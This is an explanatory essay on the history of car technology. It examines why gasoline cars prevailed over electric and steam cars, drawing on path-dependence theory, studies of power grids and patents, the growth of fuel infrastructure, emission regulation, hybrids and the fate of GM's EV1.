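Electric cars were further behind gasoline cars. The ones Foreman-Peck describes from the late 1890s needed recharging every 16 miles, and their batteries lasted two years at most. According to British estimates from 1900, an electric car cost nearly twice as much to run as a small gasoline car, even without counting the electric car's depreciation.

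If Foreman-Peck is right, gasoline won because it was the best choice for most buyers, given the machines and prices of the time. That doesn't make it the best technology engineers could have developed. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam system for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. He suggests that steam might have been better if it had received as much development. But a design from 1970 is weak evidence of what engineers could have built in 1910.

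### What would make the outcome a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the claim that society is stuck with the wrong technology needs its own evidence. People sometimes infer it from the fact that early choices have lasting effects. The paper distinguishes three degrees of path dependence.

- **First degree:** An early choice has lasting effects, but it does no harm. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life without losing anything.
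- **Second degree:** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** The choice is worse, and people knew or could have found out, and had some workable way to do better. They failed to do so anyway.

Only a third-degree case is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare because anyone who sees a better path can usually profit from it. They discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first buyer gets 10 points from technology A and only 4 from technology B, though B becomes the better choice once enough people use it. Buyers choose A one after another and never discover B's advantage. But if a company owned the patents on B and understood its potential, it could pay early buyers to choose B and recover the money from later ones.

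An early lead may not last. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format went on sale there in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months, because its tapes could record for longer. Steam and electric cars lost their early lead to gasoline in a similar way.

First-degree path dependence is the safest description of gasoline's victory, because the choice had enormous lasting effects but there is no good evidence that buyers in 1902 passed up a better car. Investors also behaved much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. The Electric Vehicle Company had plenty of money and a strong incentive to make electric cars succeed, but it failed.

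Gasoline's dominance arguably fits the second degree if we count the air pollution and climate change it caused, which buyers around 1900 could hardly have taken into account. But that is only true if there was a practical alternative. Some people argue that there would have been one if companies had spent the twentieth century improving batteries instead of engines. Liebowitz and Margolis call this "hypothetical path dependence" and consider it impossible to prove or refute, since nobody can know what that research would have found.

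That is a fair objection to broad claims about batteries. It is less convincing when applied to every claim about the electric car, because researchers can test whether particular conditions affected what manufacturers built. Electricity supply is the obvious condition to examine, and it also weakens the argument that investors will find the better path. A car company could own patents on electric cars, but it could not expect to collect most of the benefits of a national power grid, so it had little reason to pay for one.

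### Would an earlier power grid have changed the result?

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, conclude that gasoline would have won in any case. They assembled a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models that American manufacturers produced between 1895 and 1942. According to a magazine summary of the study, Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), they combined each model's specifications with information about local markets, roads, gasoline supplies and electricity generation.

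They then built a statistical model of how manufacturers chose which type of car to make. The model uses real differences between places and years to estimate how much each condition affected that choice. The researchers can then change one condition, keep the others the same, and calculate what manufacturers would have done.

Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Electric models did best in cities with many paved roads, because their heavy batteries made them hard to drive on bad roads. Electric cars cost more than gasoline cars on average, but according to Anthropocene, the difference largely disappeared when Taalbi and Nielsen compared cars with similar performance and features.

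In their main experiment, they gave the United States of 1902 the electricity supply it had in 1917 or 1922. They estimated that grids that spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance toward electric cars, most clearly in large cities. In *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021), a commentary on the study, the economic historian Gerben Bakker reports that electric cars might have reached 68% to 79% of the market with grids 20 years earlier. Carbon dioxide emissions per car could have been 60% lower.

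In their Scientific American article about this result, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen say the most plausible outcome was a mixed system, with electric cars in the cities and gasoline cars stronger in the countryside. Taalbi made a stronger claim in an interview for RNZ's *How the electric car almost became the norm* (2025), saying that "almost all car producers" would have chosen electric if electricity had come 15 years earlier, but the more modest version is easier to defend.

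The study's biggest difficulty is separating cause from effect. A county that got electricity early was probably also richer and more urban, with better roads and more engineers. Taalbi and Nielsen controlled for some of these differences, but it is hard to control for all of them. A factory's location is also an imperfect guide to where its customers lived. Foreman-Peck offers another reason why electric car makers clustered in places like Chicago and Cleveland. These cities are flat, and electric cars climbed hills badly.

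The study also gives electric cars a surprisingly long range. In Scientific American, Taalbi and Nielsen put the average at about 90 miles per charge in the 1910s, and RNZ gives 135 kilometers, or 84 miles. Other accounts give 40 to 60 miles in 1900 and 75 miles for the better cars of 1910. Batteries improved over these years, which explains part of the gap. But Oliver Fritchle got about 90 miles per charge from one of his own cars on the way to New York, and it would be odd if the average model did as well a few years later. The study's figures may come from manufacturers' specifications, which would probably describe a new battery on a good, flat road.

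The range figures matter because Taalbi and Nielsen adjusted prices for performance. If they credited electric cars with more range than drivers got in practice, the adjusted prices make the cars look like better value than they were. Anthropocene also reports that gasoline and electric cars had similar ranges in the study. For a touring driver, however, the main difference was that refilling a tank took minutes and charging a battery took hours. An earlier grid would have provided more places to charge but would not have made charging much faster.

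Germany provides a rough test of the theory. In 1905 Berlin used five times as much electricity per person as London, according to Foreman-Peck. If electricity supply had been the deciding factor, German manufacturers should have been much more likely than British ones to choose electric cars. Among new car makers, 13% of German firms chose electric, compared with 6% of British firms, but 85% of the German firms chose gasoline. This doesn't refute Taalbi and Nielsen, because one city's electricity use can't represent a whole country's and Germany had few car makers. It does, however, make a 68% to 79% share for electric cars look too high.

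A smaller effect has better support. In *Electrifying Chicago*, Taalbi and Cermeño (2023) found that electric cars, and especially electric trucks, survived unusually long in that city. They attribute this partly to its ample infrastructure, which the electricity entrepreneur Samuel Insull did much to create. In Britain, a national grid lowered electricity prices in the 1930s. Foreman-Peck notes that British firms then adopted electric delivery vehicles more enthusiastically than firms elsewhere, and the electric milk float became a familiar sight. In both places, cheap and plentiful electricity helped electric vehicles most on short, regular routes.

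If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, gasoline was a sensible choice for a manufacturer in 1902 because of the infrastructure available at the time. The same choice might have been wrong twenty years later, when far more places had electricity, but they argue that the industry had already committed itself to gasoline by then. A dominant technology may therefore have been the best one for the conditions in which it won, but a poor fit for later ones.

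### Could electric cars have kept the cities?

Taalbi and Nielsen consider a mixed system most plausible, an idea they share with David Kirsch. His book *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* describes the rise and fall of "appropriate spheres", the belief that each kind of vehicle had its own proper use. In New York in 1900, electric taxis and delivery trucks shared the streets with gasoline cars, bicycles and horses, and each served a different purpose. Kirsch doesn't think poor batteries are enough to explain why electric vehicles lost their sphere. He called that explanation the "better battery bugaboo" in a 2014 lecture, according to the historian Julia Mansfield.

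A small change to Arthur's model shows how such a division could have lasted. Suppose town buyers and touring buyers each benefit only from earlier sales within their own group. Sales to town buyers, for example, pay for charging stations and repair shops in the city. Each group starts out buying the technology it naturally prefers, and each sale strengthens that preference. Neither group has a reason to switch, so the market keeps both technologies.

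Some benefits did work this way, but others carried over from one use to another. Engineers who improved the gasoline engine for touring also improved the gasoline car for city driving. Owners could use the same gasoline car for both, whereas an electric car was hard to drive across the country. According to Mansfield's report, Kirsch thinks Ford's universal car finally ended the earlier variety of cars because people found they could use it for everything.

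The electric car industry may also have wasted some of its chances. Electricity companies had spare capacity at night, when most cars could have been charging, so they should have been natural partners for the car makers. Kirsch finds that the two industries never worked well together. Taalbi told RNZ that marketing electric cars to women as "sitting rooms on wheels" made things worse. He believes this put men off and probably led women to see the cars as limiting.

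A divided market did exist for a while, on a small scale. Electric cars sold well in New York from 1905 until at least 1914, long after gasoline had taken over the national market, and about four American firms a year kept entering the business. With cheaper electricity and better management, this urban market could well have been larger and lasted longer. It seems less likely that it would have survived once gasoline cars were far cheaper and no longer needed cranking.

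Gasoline could dominate without being the best choice for every purpose, because a household that could afford only one car had good reason to choose one that could also make trips out of town.

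## What kept gasoline cars in place for a century?

Gasoline cars stayed dominant partly because other industries had organized themselves around the engine and partly because carmakers kept improving it. The network of refineries, fuel dealers and mechanics mainly held back electric cars, which couldn't use its fuel. It gave the gasoline engine much less protection against rival engines that also burned petroleum, or against governments that wanted cleaner air. The gasoline engine survived those threats because engineers kept improving it.

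### A fuel business that already existed

Early gasoline cars didn't need filling stations because the companies that supplied lamp oil already sold gasoline. Kerosene for lamps had been the oil industry's main product since the 1860s. *Turn of the century refueling* (Melaina, 2007) describes more than 100 American refineries and a large system of storage depots and tank wagons. Standard Oil alone ran 3,573 depots in 1906, each typically serving the area within about 12 miles.

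Refiners made far more gasoline than they could sell to motorists. Around 1905 they produced about 7 million barrels a year, and the 78,000 motor vehicles in the United States burned only 600,000 of them. Cleaning shops and factories used most of the rest, and refineries sometimes dumped the surplus into rivers. At the same consumption per car, 7 million barrels would have supplied about 900,000 cars, roughly the number on American roads in 1912.

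Oil companies also had a strong reason to sell motor fuel, because they were losing lighting customers in the cities as gas and electric lamps replaced kerosene. Kerosene fell from nearly 50% of refinery output in 1904 to as little as 5% by 1930, while gasoline rose from under 10% to more than 40%.

Most early drivers bought gasoline in steel cans from a general store, or went to a garage where someone ladled it out of a barrel and poured it through a funnel. Wealthier owners could install a pump at home. One of the first city filling stations opened in Seattle in 1907, when John McLean, a Standard Oil sales manager, mounted a 30-gallon tank on a post and connected it by pipe to a nearby refinery.

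Curb pumps soon became common, usually in front of shops that wanted motorists to stop. In 1920 the pump maker Bowser surveyed 600 miles of major roads in four states and found an average of one curb pump every 0.46 miles. But waiting cars blocked traffic and caused accidents, and by 1923 fourteen major cities had banned new curb pumps. Gas stations on their own land gradually replaced the curb pumps.

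The figures for 1972, 1990 and 2019 in the table below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *There Are Currently About 142,000 Public Gasoline Stations in the United States* (2019), and the others come from Melaina.

| Year | Filling stations | All places selling gasoline | Vehicles per filling station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | A handful | | |
| 1920 | 15,000 | 75,000 to 100,000 | |
| 1924 | 46,904 | | |
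| 1929 | 121,513 | 317,000 (in 1927) | |
| 1939 | 242,000 | More than 400,000 | 130 |
| 1972 | Nearly 290,000 | | 370 |
| 1990 | 174,000 | | 1,030 |
| 2004 | About 170,000 | | 1,300 |
| 2019 | 142,000 | | 1,940 |

These counts don't all use the same definition. An industry survey in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Number of Refueling Stations Continues to Shrink* (2013) gives 207,400 stations for 1993, well above the table's 1990 figure, even though the number was falling in this period. Still, the number of stations clearly grew very quickly in the 1920s and has roughly halved since 1972.

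Filling stations spread after cars did. Car sales took off around 1910, but stations multiplied mainly between 1915 and 1925. New fuels usually face a chicken-and-egg problem, which Melaina describes for hydrogen. Drivers won't buy cars they can't refuel, carmakers won't build cars nobody will buy, and fuel companies won't build stations for cars that don't exist. Gasoline avoided this problem because shopkeepers could sell it by the can alongside other goods.

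### How cars and stations reinforced each other

Rhodes quotes the economist Richard Nelson on how growth in car ownership and fuel sales reinforced each other. A small-town garage, for example, might keep a barrel of gasoline for a few customers. If several more families buy cars, the owner sells enough fuel to pay for a pump. Drivers from the next town can then rely on refueling there, so their cars become more useful, and some of their neighbors buy cars too.

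The extra demand across the country makes it profitable for oil companies to search for new oilfields and find cheaper ways to make gasoline. Driving then costs less, which attracts more buyers. Their children learn to drive in gasoline cars and tend to buy the same kind, so the garage eventually needs a second pump.

This process has limits. By 1939 the United States had one filling station for every 130 vehicles, and Melaina considers the fuel business to have been overdeveloped by then. Another station would have made little difference to anyone's decision to buy a car, so in the terms of Arthur's model, returns had leveled off. It was still hard for a rival fuel to enter the market, but it had probably stopped getting harder.

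The later decline in stations didn't noticeably weaken the gasoline car. Fuel sellers found cheaper ways to serve more drivers from fewer sites. Only 13 states allowed self-service pumps in 1964, but 42 did by 1972, according to *Fuel Retailing in Pictures*, a history by NACS, the convenience store industry's trade association. Convenience stores sold less than 1% of American motor fuel in 1973 and now sell about 80%.

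### Why ties between industries are hard to break

Car production also created a large market for other industries. *Structure, agency and change in the car regime* (Marletto, 2011) quotes the historian Frank Geels on how much sheet steel, glass, paint and machinery carmakers were buying by the 1930s. Road builders and oil companies benefited too. Shopping malls and drive-in movies depended on customers with cars, and more and more people lived in places where they needed a car.

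Fuel taxes made gasoline cars a source of public revenue. Oregon introduced the first state gasoline tax in 1919, and by 1929 every state had one. Since 1956, federal fuel taxes have also helped pay for the interstate highways. More driving brought in more money for roads, and better roads encouraged more driving. Unruh argues in *Understanding Carbon lock in* that governments often strengthen fossil fuels' position through subsidies and other policies when they should be correcting for the damage those fuels cause.

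Many of these ties protected cars in general rather than the gasoline engine. An electric car also needs steel, glass and roads, and it is just as useful for reaching a suburban shopping mall. The ties that specifically favored gasoline were oil wells, refineries, fuel pumps, engine factories, fuel taxes, and mechanics who knew how to repair engines. By 1927, about 52,000 American garages sold gasoline.

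Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, note that earlier research on lock-in focused on effects within a single industry. They point to the ties between industries, which are usually harder to break because no single company controls both sides.

Suppose a carmaker's electric cars are expensive because it builds so few. It can increase production, accept losses for a few years, and recover the money as its costs fall. But if buyers also need charging stations, the carmaker has to persuade electricity companies to invest before there are many cars to charge. Each side has good reason to wait for the other, even if both would profit from going ahead together.

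A contract between the two could solve that problem, but the carmaker would still need mechanics, parts suppliers and landowners to invest too. New companies face an even harder task. In *Gales of creative destruction and the opportunistic incumbent*, a study of the response to California's rules on electric vehicles, Dyerson and Pilkington concluded that newcomers could enter the car market only by working with established carmakers, whose advantage lay in what a company needs to bring a car to market successfully. Dealerships and repair services are examples.

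As with the power grid, no entrepreneur could expect to collect most of the gain from a switch to electric cars. Much of it would go to other companies or to people who breathe cleaner air without paying for it.

### What carmakers chose to invent

Carmakers' own research also favored the engine. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) measured this with patents from 80 patent offices. It focused on inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, since a company is unlikely to pay for protection in all three unless it considers an invention valuable. Of these patents, 18,652 were "dirty", for combustion engines, and 6,419 were "clean", for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles.

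The researchers followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005 to learn whether companies changed what they invented when fuel became more expensive. Oil prices are similar around the world, but fuel taxes vary, so a company's exposure to higher prices depends on where it expects to sell cars.

The researchers estimated each company's exposure to fuel prices from the places where it had filed patents before 1986. In their example, a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany is assigned an average fuel price, with two thirds of the weight on the American price and one third on the German price. The actual calculation also gives larger economies more weight. The researchers then compared companies that had experienced different price changes.

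The table gives their main estimates of how a 1% increase in each factor affects the number of patents a company applies for the following year, with the other factors unchanged. Older patents count for less in the totals of past patents.

| A 1% increase in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +0.97% | −0.57% |
| The company's own past clean patents | +0.31% | No clear effect |
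| The company's own past dirty patents | +0.14% | +0.56% |
| Other inventors' clean patents in countries where the company does research | +0.27% | −0.09% |
| Other inventors' dirty patents in those countries | −0.17% | +0.15% |

A 10% increase in fuel prices goes with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer engine patents. Past engine research makes a company more inventive in both fields, but much more so in engines. On these estimates, a company with twice as many past engine patents as an otherwise identical company will apply for about 47% more new engine patents but only 10% more clean ones.

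Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a carbon tax, modeled as a permanent worldwide increase in fuel prices from 2006. If prices stayed at their 2005 level, the accumulated stock of clean patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a 10% price increase, this would still happen after 2030. With a 40% increase, clean patents would catch up in 2020, or in 2022 if the tax also reduced annual economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point.

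Path dependence can also help a challenger once it gets started, because companies tend to keep working on the technology they have a record in, whether that is engines or batteries and electric motors. Another simulation removed the influence of past patents. The gap between clean and dirty patents was smaller, but the 40% price increase did much less to close it.

These estimates depend partly on the debatable choice to count hybrids as clean even though they have engines. Leaving hybrids out didn't change the general result. But when the researchers counted them as more efficient combustion cars, the estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell by about a third, and they could no longer rule out that it was zero. Patents are also a poor measure of sales, since a company can patent many battery designs without producing a car that people want.

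A later study of car patents from 2000 to 2016, Rozendaal and Vollebergh's *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (2025), reached a partly different conclusion. It found that fuel-economy and greenhouse gas standards led companies to patent more zero-emission technology, and that taxes also contributed. But it found no evidence that these policies reduced research on combustion engines.

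Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of emission rules on clean patents. The kind of rule may explain the difference. Their measure covered limits on exhaust pollutants, which carmakers could meet by improving the engine, so they had less reason to replace it.

### A more powerful engine

The power per kilogram of cars on American roads roughly quadrupled over the past century, even though the cars also became heavier, as Perraut, Le Bihan and colleagues (2026) show in *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability*. They reconstructed the power and weight of new cars from 1910 to 2024, using the three best-selling models of each year before 1975 and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averages after that.

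The EPA also records fuel economy. The figures below are averages for all new American cars, including pickups and SUVs.

| Model year | Horsepower | Weight (pounds) | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | 4,060 | 13.1 |
| 1980 | 104 | 3,230 | 19.2 |
| 1990 | 135 | 3,430 | 21.2 |
| 2004 | 211 | 4,110 | 19.3 |
| 2020 | 246 | 4,170 | 25.4 |

Between 1980 and 2004 average power doubled but fuel economy barely changed, partly because Americans were buying more pickups and SUVs. But even among passenger cars alone, power rose by 80% over the same period and fuel efficiency by only 6.5%, according to figures Aghion and colleagues cite. Engineers were getting more out of each gallon, but carmakers used most of the gain to build faster and heavier cars.

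Drivers rarely use all that power. The German automobile club ADAC estimates that a car needs about 60 watts per kilogram to merge safely onto a modern highway. The average new American car of 2020 had nearly 100, while a Model T had less than half the ADAC minimum. Perraut and colleagues calculate that in 1920 American cars delivered 2.6% of the energy their engines could have produced by running at full power all year, and that by 2024 the figure had fallen to 0.4%.

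Buyers evidently valued the extra power anyway, for performance and sometimes for status. So an electric car that could compete with the gasoline cars of 1920 would have seemed far worse than those of 1960.

Reliability is harder to track over such a long period. One rough measure is the average age of cars on American roads, which rose from less than 6 years in 1970 to more than 12 in 2024. Better engines explain only part of the rise, because rust protection also improved and new cars became more expensive. Still, people could not have kept their cars that long if the engines had often failed beyond repair.

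### Lead, smog and expensive oil

Some improvements depended on carmakers and oil companies working together. An engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the fuel and air more strongly before the spark, but too much compression makes some of the fuel explode at the wrong moment. This knocking, as it is called, can damage the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for Charles Kettering at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound prevented it. Filling stations began selling leaded gasoline in 1923, which let carmakers design engines with higher compression. The lead also poisoned people, and children were especially vulnerable.

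Air pollution became a serious threat to the gasoline engine. The U.S. Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less of the main pollutants within five or six years. Carmakers responded mainly with the catalytic converter, which they installed in most new American cars from the 1975 model year. Inside the converter, a thin coating of metals such as platinum helps turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water.

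Lead ruins the catalyst in a catalytic converter, so cars with converters needed unleaded gasoline. Refineries changed their fuel and filling stations added pumps for it, but drivers could still fill up at the same stations in a few minutes. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996.

Improved converters could also remove nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, but they work well only when the engine gets almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel. A carburetor, the mechanical device that traditionally mixed them, could not control the proportions precisely enough. Electronic fuel injection is more precise because a sensor measures the oxygen left in the exhaust, and a small computer uses the reading to adjust how much fuel the injectors spray into the engine.

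A typical modern gasoline car is far cleaner than one from 1970. The American limit on nitrogen oxides fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 1.0 in 1981 and 0.4 in 1994. By 2009 new cars had to average 0.07 grams, about 98% less than in 1975. Actual emissions on the road can be higher than the legal limits. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to pass laboratory tests while emitting up to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

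Fuel injection can also save fuel. Aghion and colleagues call patents on such technologies "grey" because the technologies make combustion engines more efficient without replacing them. Government research subsidies were associated with more grey patents but had no clear effect on clean ones. The researchers note that most of this money was for energy efficiency, so public funding was partly helping to improve the combustion engine.

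Carmakers adapted again in response to the oil shock of 1973–74. Perraut and colleagues find that carmakers first reduced engine power and then, in 1978 and 1979, redesigned their cars to be lighter. According to EPA figures, the average new car in 1980 was about 830 pounds lighter than in 1975 and went nearly 50% farther on a gallon.

The initial drop in power may have been smaller than it appears in this research, because the data source changes in 1975, just when power seems to fall sharply. American carmakers had also changed how they rated engines in 1972, which gave lower horsepower figures for the same engine. The later recovery is clearer. Power and weight began rising again after 1983 and passed their pre-oil-shock levels by the late 2000s.

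Carmakers could buy some of the technology they needed. In *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, Gessner found that parts suppliers whose customers faced stricter European emission standards developed more low- and zero-emission technology. Carmakers under stricter rules were also more likely to bring in new suppliers with relevant expertise.

### The hybrid

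Gasoline cars had been adopting electrical parts since 1912, when Cadillac began using the electric starter. The starter needed a battery, and a generator had to keep the battery charged. Later, electronic systems began to control the spark and the fuel. Hybrids then used an electric motor to help drive the wheels.

Toyota launched the Prius, the first mass-produced hybrid, in Japan in 1997. Its electric motor can move the car at low speeds, where a gasoline engine is least efficient, and the engine can switch off when the car stops. The car also uses regenerative braking to recharge its battery. It has several of the electric car's advantages but refuels at ordinary filling stations, so it doesn't need a charging network.

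Established companies often improve an old technology when a new one threatens it. Hekkert and van den Hoed call this the sailing ship effect in *Competing technologies and the struggle towards a new dominant design*. The name comes from the idea that sailing ships improved faster once they had to compete with steamships. Hybrids fit this pattern well, and many people in the car industry thought they would be enough. Bill Reinert, the former Toyota manager, denied that the Prius was outdated and pointed out that nearly every carmaker was building hybrids. Marletto concluded in 2011 that hybrids under the car industry's control were the most likely future, with electric cars a secondary possibility.

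It is less clear whether hybrids protect the gasoline engine in the long run or help replace it. *Alternative fuel vehicles turning the corner*, a simulation study, finds that a superior new technology can fail even when it enters the market at the same time as an inferior hybrid. One plausible reason is that hybrids attract the buyers most interested in saving fuel and can use existing filling stations.

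But companies that build hybrids also gain experience with batteries, electric motors and the electronics that control them. Aghion and colleagues count that work as clean research and estimate that it makes further clean research more likely. Hybrids could therefore delay electric cars at first and make them easier to build later.

### Could the network have protected an engine that stopped improving?

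The network probably couldn't have protected an unchanged engine for a century, because many replacements could have used it too. The light steam cars of 1900 burned gasoline that their owners could buy from the same dealers, and they still lost. In the 1960s Chrysler lent about 50 turbine-engine cars to American families. They could run on diesel or kerosene, but they were expensive to build and used a lot of fuel. Mazda had more success with the rotary engine, which has a spinning rotor in place of pistons and runs on ordinary gasoline, but it also used too much fuel to become widespread.

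Each of these engines had to compete with a piston engine that kept improving. If the piston engine had not improved after 1910, one of them might well have replaced it. Most filling station owners would have been just as willing to serve the new cars.

Diesel cars give an idea of how quickly a new engine can spread when it can use the existing network. In Western Europe, diesel's share of new-car sales rose from about 14% in 1990 to more than half in 2011. Lower taxes on diesel fuel in many countries and better diesel engines helped. Stations only needed to provide enough diesel pumps, and the same companies could build and repair the cars.

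The network protected gasoline much more against electric cars, but it is hard to say how much that protection mattered. For most of the century, batteries were so heavy and stored so little energy that most drivers would probably have chosen gasoline even with a charger on every corner.

In the Clean Air Act, Congress originally wanted new cars to meet a nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile by 1976. Carmakers said they couldn't do it, and the government relaxed the requirement. The 0.4-gram limit didn't take effect until 1994. It presumably helped the carmakers that their industry was important and that so many jobs depended on it. A small industry with few suppliers might have been given less time.

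The delay gave engineers time to improve converters and fuel injection until the engine could meet the limit. Without that progress, governments would have had to choose between tolerating the smog and restricting the cars that most people depended on. Governments might have tolerated the smog for many years, especially while electric cars remained a poor substitute.

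## Why did electric cars fail to return before 2000?

Electric cars failed to return mainly because nobody could make a battery that was light, durable and cheap enough. Engineers already knew how to build the rest of the car. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, some drivers wanted electric cars, governments paid for research, and California ordered carmakers to sell them. Historians still disagree about whether carmakers could have had a better battery sooner if they had wanted one.

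### Smog, oil shocks and hot batteries

In the 1960s smog gave carmakers a reason to look at electric cars again, but they had little battery research to build on. After electric cars disappeared, the industry needed batteries only to start engines and power lights, and cheap lead-acid ones did that well enough. *Materials Research, Super Batteries, and the Technopolitics of Electric Automobility* (Eisler, 2017) reports that civilian battery research in the United States then stagnated for decades.

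In the 1960s, Joseph Kummer and Neill Weber at Ford's research laboratories invented a battery with molten sodium and sulfur on either side of a solid ceramic. Most batteries have solid electrodes in a liquid. Theirs ran at 350°C, and the electrodes would freeze if it cooled while the car was parked. If the molten materials escaped and touched, they could explode. Ford had no plans to sell the battery.

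Oil prices jumped in October 1973, and small companies such as Sebring-Vanguard in the United States and Electraction in Britain began building short-range electric cars for city use. In September 1976 Congress passed a law to fund research on electric and hybrid vehicles and to demonstrate that they could be commercially viable. Most established carmakers ran their own experiments. But all these cars used lead-acid batteries, so they were roughly the kind of electric car that had lost to gasoline sixty years earlier.

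The oil shock did lead to better battery research. In 1976 Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at Exxon, invented a rechargeable lithium battery, a forerunner of today's lithium-ion cells, but it tended to catch fire after repeated charging. The oil crisis ended long before this research could produce anything for a car. Sony didn't bring a safe version of the idea to market until 1991, and by then oil had been cheap for most of a decade.

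Eisler thinks researchers also made the problem worse by judging new batteries mainly by energy and power, which they could demonstrate quickly to their funders. Safety and durability took much longer to prove. The focus on energy and power encouraged the idea of a "super battery" that would make electric cars practical all at once, much like the one Edison had promised in 1901.

### California's zero-emission rule

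California had some of the worst air in the country, and catalytic converters hadn't solved the problem. By the late 1980s the federal government was threatening to withhold highway money unless the state did more. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the largest carmakers to sell vehicles with no emissions. These had to make up 2% of each company's sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% from 2003.

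A battery-electric car was the only practical way to comply with the rule, although the rule didn't mention batteries. General Motors (GM) had made the idea look feasible. In January 1990 its chairman, Roger Smith, presented the Impact, an electric two-seater developed from a solar-powered racing car, and in April he announced that GM would produce such a car. Eisler (2021) notes in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* that historians often treat the Impact as the immediate cause of the rule.

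The only board member to oppose the rule pointed out that batteries wear out sooner than electric motors, so an owner might have to buy several battery packs over the life of the car.

In 1991 American carmakers and the Department of Energy set up a consortium to develop better batteries. It gave its first grant to Ovonic, a small company that held the main patents on the nickel-metal hydride battery. In January 1994 an Impact with one of Ovonic's prototype packs drove more than 200 miles on a single charge in the Arizona desert.

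The batteries were still far too expensive. Ovonic charged about $6,000 per kilowatt-hour for its prototypes, 40 times the consortium's target of $150. In mid-1995 GM doubted that the price of the first production batteries could fall even to $500. At that price, a 30-kilowatt-hour pack alone would cost $15,000.

Manufacturing was difficult too. The packs overheated and lost charge while the car was parked. Engineers connected the cells in a chain, so one bad cell could disable the whole pack. Toyota had the same problem with the small battery in its Prius hybrid and traced many of the failures to metal dust and lint in the factory.

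In early 1996 carmakers persuaded the board to drop the quotas for 1998 to 2002. In return they agreed to build about 1,800 zero-emission vehicles between 1998 and 2000, meet stricter limits on their other cars and continue their research. Carmakers had won a delay, as they had with the nitrogen oxide limit in the 1970s, and did not have to sell electric cars in large numbers until 2003.

### The EV1

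GM turned the Impact into the EV1 and began leasing it in December 1996. The Henry Ford museum's *General Motors' EV1* calls it probably the best electric car made up to that time. It accelerated well, had an aluminum frame and a very streamlined body, and used a heat pump to warm the cabin.

The EV1's engineers had to save energy wherever they could because the battery held so little. Witzenburg (2019), in *GM EV1 Set Stage for Tesla, Modern EVs*, says the first battery pack stored as much energy as half a gallon of gasoline. The pack made up nearly 40% of the car's weight, about the same proportion as in the electric cars of 1900.

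| | 1997 lead-acid | 1999 lead-acid | 1999 nickel-metal hydride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery weight | 533 kg | 594 kg | 481 kg |
| Energy stored | 16.5 kWh | 18.7 kWh | 26.4 kWh |
| Energy per kilogram | 31 Wh | 31 Wh | 55 Wh |
| Range | 50–70 miles | 55–95 miles | 140 miles |

The ranges aren't directly comparable. The first is Witzenburg's figure for gentle city driving in warm weather, and the second is from the manufacturer's specifications. The third is from a standard driving test in the U.S. Department of Energy's *1999 General Motors EV1 w/NiMH*, which also gives a recharging time of about seven hours. Under the official American test procedure of the time, the EV1 went 78 miles with lead-acid batteries and 142 with nickel-metal hydride.

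A range of 142 miles was enough for many commuters, but cold weather reduced it, and GM didn't offer the nickel-metal hydride battery in Arizona because it performed badly in the heat. The EV1 also had only two seats. According to Autoblog's *At Witz' End* (2008), stretching it to seat four would have cut its range by about 25%.

The usual count of EV1s is 1,117, but Witzenburg gives about 1,000 built and 800 leased. Drivers leased the car for $349 to $574 a month, depending on the model and location, and could not buy it.

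Estimates of the cost vary even more. Witzenburg says GM spent half a billion dollars on development. GM spokesman Dave Barthmuss put the company's losses at "well over $1 billion", according to Leftlane News' *GM debunks "Who Killed the Electric Car?" film* (2006). That is about $900,000 for each of the 1,117 cars built. An industry insider's estimate of $80,000 per car supposedly included research and development, but that would total only $89 million, so it must leave out most of the development costs.

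Demand for the EV1 is hard to judge from so few cars. GM leased 288 in the first year, although analysts had expected a market of 5,000 to 20,000 a year. The drivers who leased one were devoted to it, and a later applicant heard that the waiting list had a few thousand names. But the monthly payments covered only a small part of what the cars had cost GM, so we can't tell from the waiting list how many people would have paid the full price.

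### Why GM took the cars back

GM stopped making the EV1 in 1999 and had taken back all the leased cars by the end of August 2004. It crushed most of them. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Death of the EV-1* reports that only 40 survived, which went to museums, other institutions and GM's own research.

GM said it couldn't make money on the EV1 and couldn't safely leave the cars on the road. Witzenburg, who managed testing and development for the program, says the company worried about legal liability for aging 300-volt batteries. State laws would also have required it to provide parts and service for years. The safety concern had some basis. In 2000 GM recalled 450 of the first EV1s because a charging part could overheat, after 16 incidents that included at least one fire.

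The 2006 documentary *Who Killed the Electric Car?* accused GM and the oil companies of conspiring to get rid of the EV1. GM denied this, but critics had good reason to doubt its explanation. In 2002, 58 drivers sent GM checks and offered to take over all maintenance if they could keep their cars, and GM returned the money.

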